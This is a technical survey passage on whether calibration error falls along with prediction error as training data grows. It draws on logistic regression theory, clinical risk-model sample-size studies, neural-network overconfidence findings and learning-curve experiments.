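Without regularization, the theory also requires enough examples for a finite best set of weights to exist. In one noisy setting studied by Clarté and colleagues, a plane could separate the training classes perfectly when there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per input variable. Training then keeps increasing the weights, which pushes the predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1. The same can happen in neural networks that fit their whole training set.

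### When the model has the wrong form

A model with the wrong form can't reach the true probabilities however much data it gets. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, more data removes only part of the excess loss. The part that remains is the loss of the best model of that form minus the loss of the best predictor.

Clarté and colleagues generated labels from a probit curve and fitted an unregularized logistic model to them. At a probability of 0.75, the calibration gap levelled off at about 0.0011 as training data grew, instead of falling to zero. A gap this small hardly matters, but the probit and logistic curves have almost the same shape. Real data may differ more from the model, and the gap may then be larger.

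With a larger mismatch, prediction error can reach its minimum while calibration error stays above zero. Suppose one input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the true probabilities of class 1 are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. With unlimited data, logistic regression with an intercept gives about 0.28, 0.63 and 0.88. All three are on the correct side of 0.5, so the prediction error equals the Bayes error of 0.2, but the ECE is still 0.11.

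A model can be less overconfident when its form is wrong than when it is right. Bai and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 3,072 inputs per image. They then replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the model's form correct, and trained again. The model was overconfident in both cases, but more so with the artificial labels. Overconfidence therefore also appeared when the data didn't meet the theory's assumptions of two classes and normal inputs.

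### Sample size in clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians study the same problem when they decide how many patients they need to develop a risk model. They usually summarize calibration by the calibration slope, $b$ in

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b \times (\text{the model's logit}),$$

which they estimate on patients who were not used to fit the model, or by resampling. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predicted risks are too extreme, and above 1 they are too close to the average. If $b$ is 0.8 and $a$ is zero, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 85%. In the formula of Bai and colleagues, the slope is the multiplier on the fitted score, and in the example with 10,000 training examples it is 0.94.

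The slope detects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate overall, but it can miss other errors. In the example with three input values, the slope is exactly 1 because no rescaling of the logits would reduce the log loss, yet ECE is 0.11.

Clinical studies also tend to report discrimination instead of prediction error. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on calibration, since rescaling the logits changes the predicted risks but not their order.

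Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, measured how both errors change with the number of patients. One dataset had 5,914 women with ovarian tumours, a third of which were malignant. The other had 4,888 patients with suspected coronary artery disease, 44% of whom had the disease. They fitted unregularized logistic regression to 100 random patients, refitted it as they added 50 at a time up to 3,000, and repeated this 500 times. At each step they used resampling to correct the results for overfitting. The table gives the medians at four sample sizes for each dataset.

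| Dataset | Patients | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours (7 parameters) | 250 | 0.81 | 0.914 |
| | 350 | 0.88 | 0.916 |
| | 450 | 0.92 | 0.916 |
| | 500 | 0.92 | 0.918 |
| Coronary disease (12 parameters) | 300 | 0.77 | 0.706 |
| | 700 | 0.89 | 0.713 |
| | 850 | 0.91 | 0.717 |
| | 1,500 | 0.95 | 0.719 |

Calibration and discrimination improved together, but discrimination changed too little to be a good guide to calibration. Someone watching only the AUC of the ovarian model might have stopped adding data at 250 patients, when the predicted risks were still much too extreme. The last two rows for each dataset slightly overstate how good the calibration was, because they were recorded once the slope had been at least 0.9 twice in a row, as the stopping rule required.

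The coronary results fit the $d/n$ rate well. Multiplying the slope's shortfall from 1 by the number of patients gives values between 68 and 77 at all four sizes, so the shortfall is roughly proportional to $1/n$. For the ovarian data, the product falls from 47 to 38, so the shortfall shrank somewhat faster than $1/n$.

Christodoulou and colleagues also tried Firth's correction, which reduces the bias that makes fitted weights too large in small samples. With 250 ovarian patients, it raised the calibration slope from 0.81 to 0.94 and left discrimination unchanged, with an AUC of 0.914. Doubling the number of patients improved calibration less than this correction did.

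Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, asked whether a standard sample-size formula works when a model discriminates well. The formula, by Riley and colleagues, aims for a slope of at least 0.9. In the simulations, unregularized logistic regression had ten inputs and the correct form. For each setting, the researchers searched for the smallest sample at which the slope averaged at least 0.9 and fell below 0.8 in no more than a fifth of repetitions. They used between 300 and 2,000 simulated training sets for each sample size they tried. These are the results for normal inputs and a disease that affects 10% of patients:

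| AUC | Patients needed | Patients by formula | Fits with a separation warning at the formula's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,746 | 1,857 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 1,267 | 1,143 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 904 | 755 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 769 | 519 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 693 | 366 | 35% |

The warning appears when a fitted model makes near-certain predictions, a sign that it has almost separated the two classes in its training data. The warning became common at an AUC of 0.90, though the fitting software never reported a failure. Liang and colleagues suggest that this near-separation undermines the approximations behind the formula.

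Tasks with a higher AUC needed fewer patients, so at a fixed sample size they would have a better calibration slope. But the formula reduced the sample size too much. For a disease affecting 20% of patients and an AUC of 0.90, it recommended 255 patients when 482 were needed, and the average slope at 255 was about 0.80. Planners who rely on the formula would therefore get the least reliable risk estimates from the models with the highest AUC.

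Liang and colleagues found a similar shortfall in real stroke data, for which the formula recommended 1,492 patients. Unregularized logistic regression on a sample of that size had a slope of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.796. With L2 regularization on the same patients, the slope was 1.01 and the AUC was 0.794.

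## How fitting the training set separates the two errors in neural networks

A large neural network can classify all of its training examples correctly, even those with wrong or improbable labels. It can then reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident, as logistic regression can when a plane separates the classes. Meanwhile, its prediction error on new cases may keep falling while its calibration error rises.

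### Confidence after the last training mistake

In a two-class network, let the margin $m$ be the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of the other class. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. On a correctly classified training example, log loss keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Doubling the weights and offsets in the network's last layer doubles every margin. If the network makes no mistakes on its training set, this lowers the training loss without changing any of its predictions.

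The table gives a simplified example in which every training and test case has the same margin. The network classifies all its training examples correctly, and its test error falls slightly as training continues.

| Margin | Confidence | Training log loss | Test error | Test ECE | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 20% | 0.081 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 18% | 0.162 | 0.74 |
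| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 17% | 0.170 | 1.36 |

Test error falls by three points while ECE doubles. Test log loss rises even faster, because a wrong answer with a large margin $m$ has a log loss of about $m$.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that larger margins increase ECE in bins where the network is already overconfident and its accuracy doesn't improve enough to compensate. In an underconfident bin, the higher confidence from larger margins can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

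### The 2017 finding

Guo and colleagues made this problem widely known. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Prediction error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.6% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
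| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made 17 fewer mistakes per 100 images than LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, and LeNet's only from 1.664 to 1.656. The ResNet's predictions were therefore much more informative about the images, but its confidence was on the wrong scale. After rescaling, it had a lower ECE than LeNet as well as fewer mistakes.

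The two errors can also separate within one training run. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 over several hundred epochs, or passes through the training set. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth. Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error improved from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had traded good probabilities for accuracy.

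Log loss measures calibration only indirectly, but they also fitted a new temperature at successive points in training. The best temperature kept rising, so the network's confidence needed more and more correction. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) confirms this pattern by splitting the validation loss into its two parts. As the network overfitted, its accuracy stayed constant and its refinement error was nearly flat, so the rise in loss came from calibration error.

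Guo and colleagues also found that making a ResNet deeper or wider tended to lower its prediction error but raise its ECE. Increasing weight decay, the neural-network version of the L2 penalty, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. The researchers did not claim to have shown what caused the miscalibration, and their explanation, based on training loss, can't be used to predict a given network's ECE.

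### Calibration on training data and on new data

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a more quantitative account. They measured ECE on the training examples as well as on test examples, and wrote

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|.$$

This inequality is true of any two numbers. The content of their account lies in two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss. They claim that training ECE is usually close to zero, even when the network still makes many mistakes on its training set. They also claim that the difference between test ECE and training ECE, which they call the calibration generalization gap, is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. Together, the claims imply

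$$\text{test ECE} \lesssim |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|.$$

To test this, they used CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. A generative model produced the images and another network labelled them. Most of the experiments used only cars and trucks. In the main one, they trained a small image transformer, a network that divides each picture into patches and learns how the patches relate, on 10,000 images for 100 epochs. They examined it after three different numbers of batches, the small groups of images used for each weight update:

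- At batch 608, the test error was still high, but the network was well calibrated on both training and test images.
- At batch 992, the test error was lower, but test ECE had begun to rise. The network now gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more.
- At batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were both close to zero. Test ECE was close to the test error, and most of the predictions were in the highest confidence bin.

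The network was best calibrated up to about batch 1,000, when both ECEs were below 0.05 but the test error was still above 20%.

Carrell and colleagues then trained eight networks for 100 epochs each, on training sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Among the finished networks, test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. They also trained a network on a million images, using each image only once. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

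The comparison is slightly uneven because the eight networks had finished training, while the points for the fresh-data network came from different moments in a single run. Carrell and colleagues report similar results when they use only finished fresh-data networks. With all ten classes, networks that reused their images also gave a nearly straight line.

### Why the generalization gap limits ECE

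Carrell and colleagues presented their bound as an observation and left its explanation open. A short argument shows when it must hold. Let $a_{\text{train}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{train}}$ be the accuracy and average confidence on training data, and $a_{\text{test}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{test}}$ the same quantities on test data. Suppose the network is overconfident in every test bin and is on average no more confident on test data than on training data. Then

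$$\text{test ECE} = \bar{c}_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \bar{c}_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}} \;\le\; (a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}) + \text{training ECE}.$$

The last step uses the fact that average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than ECE. If training ECE is zero, only the generalization gap remains.

For example, a network might be right on 90% of its training examples with an average confidence of 0.90. On new data its accuracy drops to 80%, but its average confidence drops only to 0.88, because the network cannot detect that its answers have become less reliable. Its test ECE is then 0.08, below the generalization gap of 0.10.

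Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, the generalization gap equals the test error, and the bound requires only that calibration error be no larger than prediction error, which is true of any overconfident model. The bound therefore holds almost automatically late in training, and measurements from earlier, when training error is still above zero, are a stronger test. Carrell and colleagues took such measurements on several types of network, including ResNets, image transformers and older convolutional designs, and the bound held throughout training.

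The same formula explains the nearly straight line across the eight networks. Their confidence was close to 1 by the end of training, so their ECE had to be close to their prediction error.

### What more training data changes

A larger training set is harder to memorize, and what a network learns from it applies better to new cases. Both effects reduce the generalization gap, which limits how overconfident the network can be. Carrell and colleagues suggest that stronger regularization and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, improve calibration for the same reason.

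How useful prediction error is as a guide to calibration depends on whether the network has memorized its training data. If it has, its prediction error equals its generalization gap, so a lower error leaves less room for ECE. A network that trains on each example only once has almost no generalization gap at any level of error, so its ECE can be low whether it is wrong 5% or 20% of the time. At a prediction error of 20%, the first network could have an ECE of nearly 0.2 and the second an ECE of nearly zero. Most language models are closer to the second case because they train on much of their initial text only once.

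Memorization also changes the calibration error that a model approaches with unlimited data. In the logistic regression of the previous section, ECE fell to zero as prediction error approached the Bayes error. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its prediction error, so its ECE can't fall below the Bayes error. The Bayes error is probably low on CIFAR-5m, because another network labeled the images and likely left little randomness in the labels. On medical or financial outcomes, where the Bayes error is often large, a network that memorizes could remain badly calibrated even if it always chose the best answer.

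Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this for logistic regression with at least as many inputs as training examples. The labels came from a logistic model and were partly random, but the trained model had enough inputs to fit every label. Wu and colleagues compared the trained model at two points during gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss.

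If training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows, and prediction error approaches the Bayes error. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and log loss on new data becomes infinite. The average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities ($S$ in the previous section) then stays above a fixed positive value however many examples there are, although Wu and colleagues note that prediction error may still approach the Bayes error.

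The theorem does not give a practical stopping rule, because the right time to stop depends on the true weights. It also does not explain the gain in accuracy that Guo and colleagues saw late in training. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, which used 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, both prediction error and log loss got worse once the model began to fit every label. In real networks, the best stopping point can differ between measures, as Berta and colleagues found for the calibration and refinement parts of log loss.

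### Later tests of the account

Carrell and colleagues say that neither of their claims is true of every network. Experiments from 2026 support both claims for standard training. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports results for a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with log loss and four optimizers (rules for updating the weights). SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small random batches, AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, Muon evens out the update across directions, and SAM favours weights around which the loss changes little. The test results are from the training step with the best validation result.

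| Optimizer | Training ECE | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 24.8% | 0.081 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 19.7% | 0.065 |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 19.3% | 0.061 |
| SAM | 0.006 | 15.0% | 0.020 |

All four networks classified at least 99.5% of their training images correctly. Test ECE was well below test error for each one. The more accurate networks were better calibrated, though the difference between Muon and AdamW was within the variation between runs.

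The ranking no longer held when the researchers changed the loss. Label smoothing trains a network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class. With SAM, it lowered the test error from 15.0% to 13.8% but raised test ECE from 0.020 to 0.067. With SGD, it lowered the test error by almost six percentage points and left ECE unchanged.

Squared error on the raw logits had a more extreme effect. This loss is not the Brier score, because it compares the logits, not the probabilities, with the targets 1 and 0. With ten classes, a network that reaches those targets exactly gives the correct class a probability of only

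$$\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 0.23.$$

A network that classifies every training example correctly, but with an average confidence of only about 0.23, has a training ECE of about 0.77, and its generalization gap may still be small. Low training ECE therefore depends on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, which is why Carrell and colleagues limited their claims to log loss.

Differentially private training is a counterexample with log loss itself. It limits how much any single training example can affect the model, usually by shrinking each example's gradient if it exceeds a set size (clipping) and then adding random noise. Since this discourages memorization, one might expect it to improve calibration.

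*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite on all seven of its image and text tasks. On Food101, a set of food photographs, private training raised prediction error from 17.6% to 24.2% and ECE from 0.035 to 0.154. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, it raised prediction error from 8.6% to 15.0% and ECE from 0.028 to 0.149.

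Memorization is unlikely to explain why private training makes models overconfident. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in logistic regression with only two inputs, a model too simple to memorize much. Private training left its accuracy about the same but pushed most of its predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. From controlled experiments, they concluded that gradient clipping was the likely cause. Confident mistakes produce the largest gradients under log loss, so clipping weakens the updates that do the most to keep confidence down. A model with a small generalization gap can therefore still be poorly calibrated if the training method changes the gradients of the loss.

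There is a proof that training and test calibration must be close, but it needs a stronger condition than a small gap in error. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, consider every possible measurement of a model's behaviour on an example, scaled from 0 to 1. If the training and test averages of each measurement typically differ by at most $\delta$, then for bins of width $\tau$

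$$|\text{expected training ECE} - \text{expected test ECE}| \le \frac{\delta}{\tau}.$$

The proof treats each bin's calibration gap as one such measurement and adds up the differences over $1/\tau$ bins. With ten bins, $\delta$ must be 0.005 or less to keep the two ECEs within 0.05 of each other.

Kulynych and colleagues show that differential privacy can guarantee the condition, but only when privacy is very strict. At the privacy level behind the Food101 and QNLI results, their formula allows the averages to differ by up to 0.999, which is almost no restriction. Even a strict guarantee would only keep the two ECEs close, and both could still be high. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives another bound on the same difference. The main term in that bound measures how strongly the trained model depends on its particular training examples.

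### Curvature and margins during training

The claim that training ECE is near zero may not hold throughout training. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* tracked a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. It rose and fell with the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. The table gives the correlation between ECE and curvature during training, averaged over four learning rates. GD is gradient descent that uses the whole training set for each update.

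| Optimizer | Training ECE and curvature | Test ECE and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Low curvature does not seem to cause good calibration. SAM kept curvature lower than GD and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked about as high as theirs. Muon's training ECE peaked much lower, though Muon did not stay in regions of low curvature.

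The researchers explain the correlation through the margins. With several classes, let $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that $m$ is negative for a wrong answer, and let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m}$ over the examples. If a network with $K$ classes has no training mistakes, accuracy is 1 in every bin and training ECE is simply the average shortfall from full confidence. They prove that

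$$\frac{Q}{K} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q.$$

The curvature is also at most a multiple of $Q$, as long as the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights. As training increases the margins, $Q$ shrinks, so both quantities fall towards zero.

On test data, only the upper limit on ECE remains. Each wrong answer has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the sum used to compute $Q$, so $Q$ can't be smaller than the test error. This limit therefore can't show that test ECE is below the prediction error, however large the training margins become. Training with Muon, for example, produced unusually large training margins and almost no training ECE, but severe overconfidence on test images.

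The researchers suspected that many of these training margins would collapse after a small change to the image. They added two penalties to the log loss, one for predictions that shift when someone alters the image slightly to mislead the network, and one for margins that change steeply with the input. For the 20-layer ResNet trained with Muon, the penalties cut test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019, while test error fell only from 19.7% to 18.3%. With SAM, ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017.

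## Experiments that vary the size of the training set

Researchers test whether the two errors fall together by training the same kind of classifier on sets of increasing size and measuring both errors each time. A graph of an error against training-set size is called a learning curve. In the experiments below, prediction error almost always falls as the training set grows. Calibration error often falls too, but less reliably.

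### The column-buckling study

In the column-stability task of Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, each simulated column has sixteen stiffness values along its length. The three datasets differ only in which values they allow. BIC 1 allows two, BIC 2 allows three, and BIC 3 allows any value from 1 to 8.

The study compared three kinds of classifier. A Gaussian process classifier assumes that similar columns have similar probabilities of being stable, and averages over many functions that fit the training examples. A support vector classifier fits the boundary that best separates the classes. Its scores aren't probabilities, so the researchers converted them with Platt scaling, using cross-validation on the training data. They also trained ten neural networks, each with three hidden layers of 200 units, from different random starting weights, and tested them individually and as an ensemble.

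The researchers trained each classifier on training sets of 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins. The table gives the correlation between prediction error and ECE across the six sizes.

| Classifier | BIC 1 | BIC 2 | BIC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.691 | 0.967 | 0.995 |
| Support vector | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.981 | 0.731 | 0.983 |
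| Single networks | 0.850 | 0.612 | 0.659 |
| Single networks, errors averaged over the ten | 0.969 | 0.656 | 0.936 |

The row for single networks uses all ten networks at each size, so each correlation covers 60 points. The last row uses the mean prediction error and mean ECE of the ten networks at each size, which leaves six points.

All the correlations are positive, from 0.612 to 0.995. On BIC 3, averaging over the ten networks raises the correlation from 0.659 to 0.936, so differences between networks trained on the same number of examples hid much of the trend. On BIC 2, averaging hardly raises it, so random starting weights can't be the main reason for the weaker relationship there.

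The support vector classifier's ECE fell with its prediction error even though Platt scaling had already corrected its probabilities. This is probably because Platt scaling also needs data, and 200 examples are few for fitting both the boundary and the correction.

Prediction error and calibration error are more likely to be closely linked in these tasks because the simulation always gives the same result for the same column. The labels therefore contain no randomness, and the Bayes error is zero. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible classifier could bring both errors close to zero. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues recommend further tests on laboratory data, which may contain random variation.

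### What "weakly correlated" means

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues called the two errors "at most weakly correlated" because the overall correlation was 0.516, which is lower than any correlation in the table. Many researchers would call that a moderate correlation. A straight line through the points accounts for 27% of the variance in ECE (0.516² ≈ 0.27).

A correlation of this size is not much help in predicting calibration. When a classifier's ECE is predicted from its prediction error, the typical mistake is still 86% as large as it would be without that information ($\sqrt{1-0.27}$). If the two errors are jointly normal, the more accurate of two randomly chosen classifiers has the lower ECE about 67% of the time, compared with 94% at a correlation of 0.981.

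The figure pools tasks of different difficulty and different types of model, which matters more than the word "weakly". It may also give some types of model far more weight than others. If each classifier counts once, 180 of the 234 points are single networks, and the Gaussian process, support vector and ensemble classifiers account for only 18 each.

### Correlation within groups and correlation after pooling

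A pooled correlation between prediction error and calibration error can be close to zero even when the two are perfectly correlated within every group. Suppose there are two model families, each with three models trained on different amounts of data.

| Family | Prediction errors | ECEs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 1 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 | 1 |
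| A and B pooled | | | −0.08 |

Within each family, more data lowers both errors in exact proportion. But family B makes half as many mistakes as family A on average and has three times the ECE. This difference between the families cancels the trend within them. In terms of covariance, which is correlation before it is scaled to lie between −1 and 1,

$$\underbrace{-0.0003}_{\text{pooled}} \;=\; \underbrace{0.0017}_{\text{average within families}} \;+\; \underbrace{(-0.0020)}_{\text{between family averages}}.$$

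Someone who wants better calibration from family A should therefore give it more data. Choosing the most accurate of the six models gives a prediction error of 0.05 and an ECE of 0.06, although the best model in family A has an ECE of only 0.02. Family B's ECE is also higher than its prediction error, so its models must be underconfident on some predictions.

Pooling can also create a correlation. Suppose three models have prediction errors of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 on an easy task, with ECEs of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. On a hard task, three other models have prediction errors of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, with ECEs of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.09. The correlation is zero on each task but 0.99 when the tasks are pooled, because both errors are higher on the hard task.

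Mohammadzadeh and colleagues point out that a larger range of possible columns, as in the buckling dataset BIC 3, typically leads to more mistakes. They also found that single networks tended to be less well calibrated than the Gaussian process and support vector classifiers on the same dataset. The pooled figure of 0.516 mixes these differences between datasets and models with the effect of training size, so it can't be used to estimate that effect.

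Subtracting each group's average before pooling removes the differences between those averages, but this only partly solves the problem. In the example with families A and B, it raises the correlation from −0.08 to 0.71, which is still below 1 because ECE rises by 0.2 points per point of prediction error in family A and by 1.2 in family B. Calculating a separate correlation for each model type and dataset, as in the first table, avoids this problem.

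### What six training sizes can establish

Most of the correlations within groups rest on only six points. A standard way to estimate their uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ from $n$ points into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{with a standard error of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With six points, the standard error is 0.58. For the ensembles on BIC 2, where $r$ is 0.731, the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.97, so the data for that group alone are compatible with anything from a slightly negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. For the ensembles on BIC 3, where $r$ is 0.983, the interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998.

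These intervals are rough because Fisher's method assumes independent points from a joint normal distribution, whereas the researchers chose the training sizes and tested every classifier on the same cases. Even so, seven of the nine intervals for the Gaussian process, support vector and ensemble classifiers lie entirely above zero. The agreement across classifiers and datasets is better evidence than any single correlation.

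The correlation between the two errors can also be below 1 when both fall at every step. Suppose that, over six training-set sizes, prediction error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, while ECE falls from 0.050 to 0.048, 0.046, 0.040, 0.030 and 0.010. Their correlation is only 0.69 because prediction error falls mostly at the start and ECE mostly at the end. The correlations of 0.691 and 0.731 in the buckling study may partly reflect curves like these, since Mohammadzadeh and colleagues report that more data consistently lowered both errors.

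Even a correlation of 1 between prediction error and ECE along a learning curve would not show that reducing prediction error reduces ECE, because the size of the training set affects both. The straight line that theory predicts for logistic regression also arises from this shared dependence. To find out whether accuracy itself improves calibration, an experimenter would have to keep the training set fixed and change accuracy in some other way.

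### When confidence stays high on small training sets

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found the same trend in a network with far more capacity. They trained a wide ResNet on between 5% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images, for 200 passes through the data. Networks trained on fewer images were more overconfident.

They attributed this mainly to the drop in accuracy. A network that memorizes its training set ends up confident whatever the size of the set, but its accuracy on new images depends much more on how many examples it was trained on.

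A second experiment shows this within one network. Zhao and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from half of the classes and none from the other half.

| Classes | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 84.1% | 0.909 | 0.068 |
| A tenth of the training images | 39.6% | 0.728 | 0.332 |

The network's accuracy was 44 points lower on the classes with few images, but its confidence was only 18 points lower.

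Zhao and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier can behave this way on a task they constructed, using training sets of $n$ and $30n$ examples. If the limit on the weights is loose enough, the classifier is almost fully confident in every answer after training on either set. With a probability of at least 90%, the larger set gives perfect accuracy, while the smaller one leaves a prediction error of at least $1/(20n)$ because it is likely to miss some of the task's rare features. The guaranteed difference is only 0.05 percentage points when $n = 100$, so the theorem supports the direction of the CIFAR-100 result but not its size.

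Training methods that give equal accuracy can differ in calibration, especially when labelled data is scarce. *Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles that also learn from unlabelled images, using 1,000 to 40,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two kinds of ensemble were equally accurate at every size, but those that used unlabelled images had a lower ECE. Their advantage was large on small and medium training sets and gradually shrank as the sets grew, more slowly on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

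Regularization can also affect how much a larger training set helps. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) tested kernel methods, which compare each new case with the training examples, on an artificial task with one input. It measured smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with gradually varying weights. With the training size fixed, a regularization penalty that was too weak or too strong increased the calibration error. Another test varied the training size, using kernel ridge regression with the penalty adjusted to each size according to the paper's theory. Calibration error fell as the number of examples grew.

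### A fine-tuned model whose ECE did not fall steadily

More recently, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that was pretrained on a large amount of text. Laya reads a message and a question with a fixed list of answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. The table gives averages where there was more than one run.

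| Training examples | Runs | Prediction error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 25.7% | 0.067 |
| 281 | 1 | 25.4% | 0.096 |
| 564 | 2 | 20.2% | 0.041 |
| 987 | 1 | 17.3% | 0.052 |
| 1,413 | 2 | 15.2% | 0.062 |
| 2,108 | 1 | 13.0% | 0.061 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.070 |

Prediction error roughly halved, while ECE ended about where it began. From 564 examples to the full set, prediction error fell by seven points and ECE rose by almost three. All four runs on the full set had a higher ECE than either run on 564 examples, but those two runs differed by 2.3 points, so the evidence for a real rise is limited. Khan and Misri conclude that the size of the training set doesn't determine how well calibrated the model is, and recommend checking calibration on data from the intended use.

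Across the seven training set sizes, the correlation between prediction error and ECE is 0.38, with a 95% interval of about −0.53 to 0.88. Without the run on 281 examples, the correlation is −0.18, so its sign depends on that one run.

Laya was overconfident on average with both the smallest training set (143 examples) and the largest (2,818), by 4.8 and 6.6 points respectively. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its prediction error. Laya's prediction error was lower with the largest set than with the smallest, but its ECE as a share of that error rose from 26% to 53%.

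This curve is hard to compare with the others for two reasons. The training procedure sets aside a tenth of the examples to fit temperatures, which is only 14 examples in the smallest set. It also makes four passes through the training examples regardless of how many there are, so the smallest set produced 12 weight updates and the full set 160. The models trained on little data therefore had little opportunity to move away from the original model.

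Khan and Misri retrained on two of the smaller sets for about 160 updates to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of updates. Each result comes from one run, and the runs used the same random seed.

| Training examples | Error, 4 passes | ECE, 4 passes | Error, about 160 updates | ECE, about 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 25.7% | 0.067 | 23.8% | 0.206 |
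| 564 | 21.3% | 0.053 | 19.4% | 0.131 |
| 2,818 | 13.1% | 0.072 | 13.1% | 0.072 |

Whether more data improved calibration in this experiment depended on what the researchers held constant. With four passes over the training set, ECE hardly depended on the number of examples. When they instead held the number of updates roughly equal, ECE fell by almost two-thirds between the smallest set and the largest, and prediction error fell by more than ten points.

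On each of the small sets, the extra training on the same examples lowered prediction error by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and more than doubled ECE. Memorization is a likely reason, because reaching 160 updates took 54 passes through the set of 143 examples. Khan and Misri did not measure how closely the model fitted its training examples, so they could not confirm this.

The buckling study also fixed the number of passes through the data, at 50 for every training-set size. If the batch size stayed the same, training on 10,000 examples therefore involved 50 times as many updates as training on 200. Its learning curves thus combine the effects of more data and more updates.

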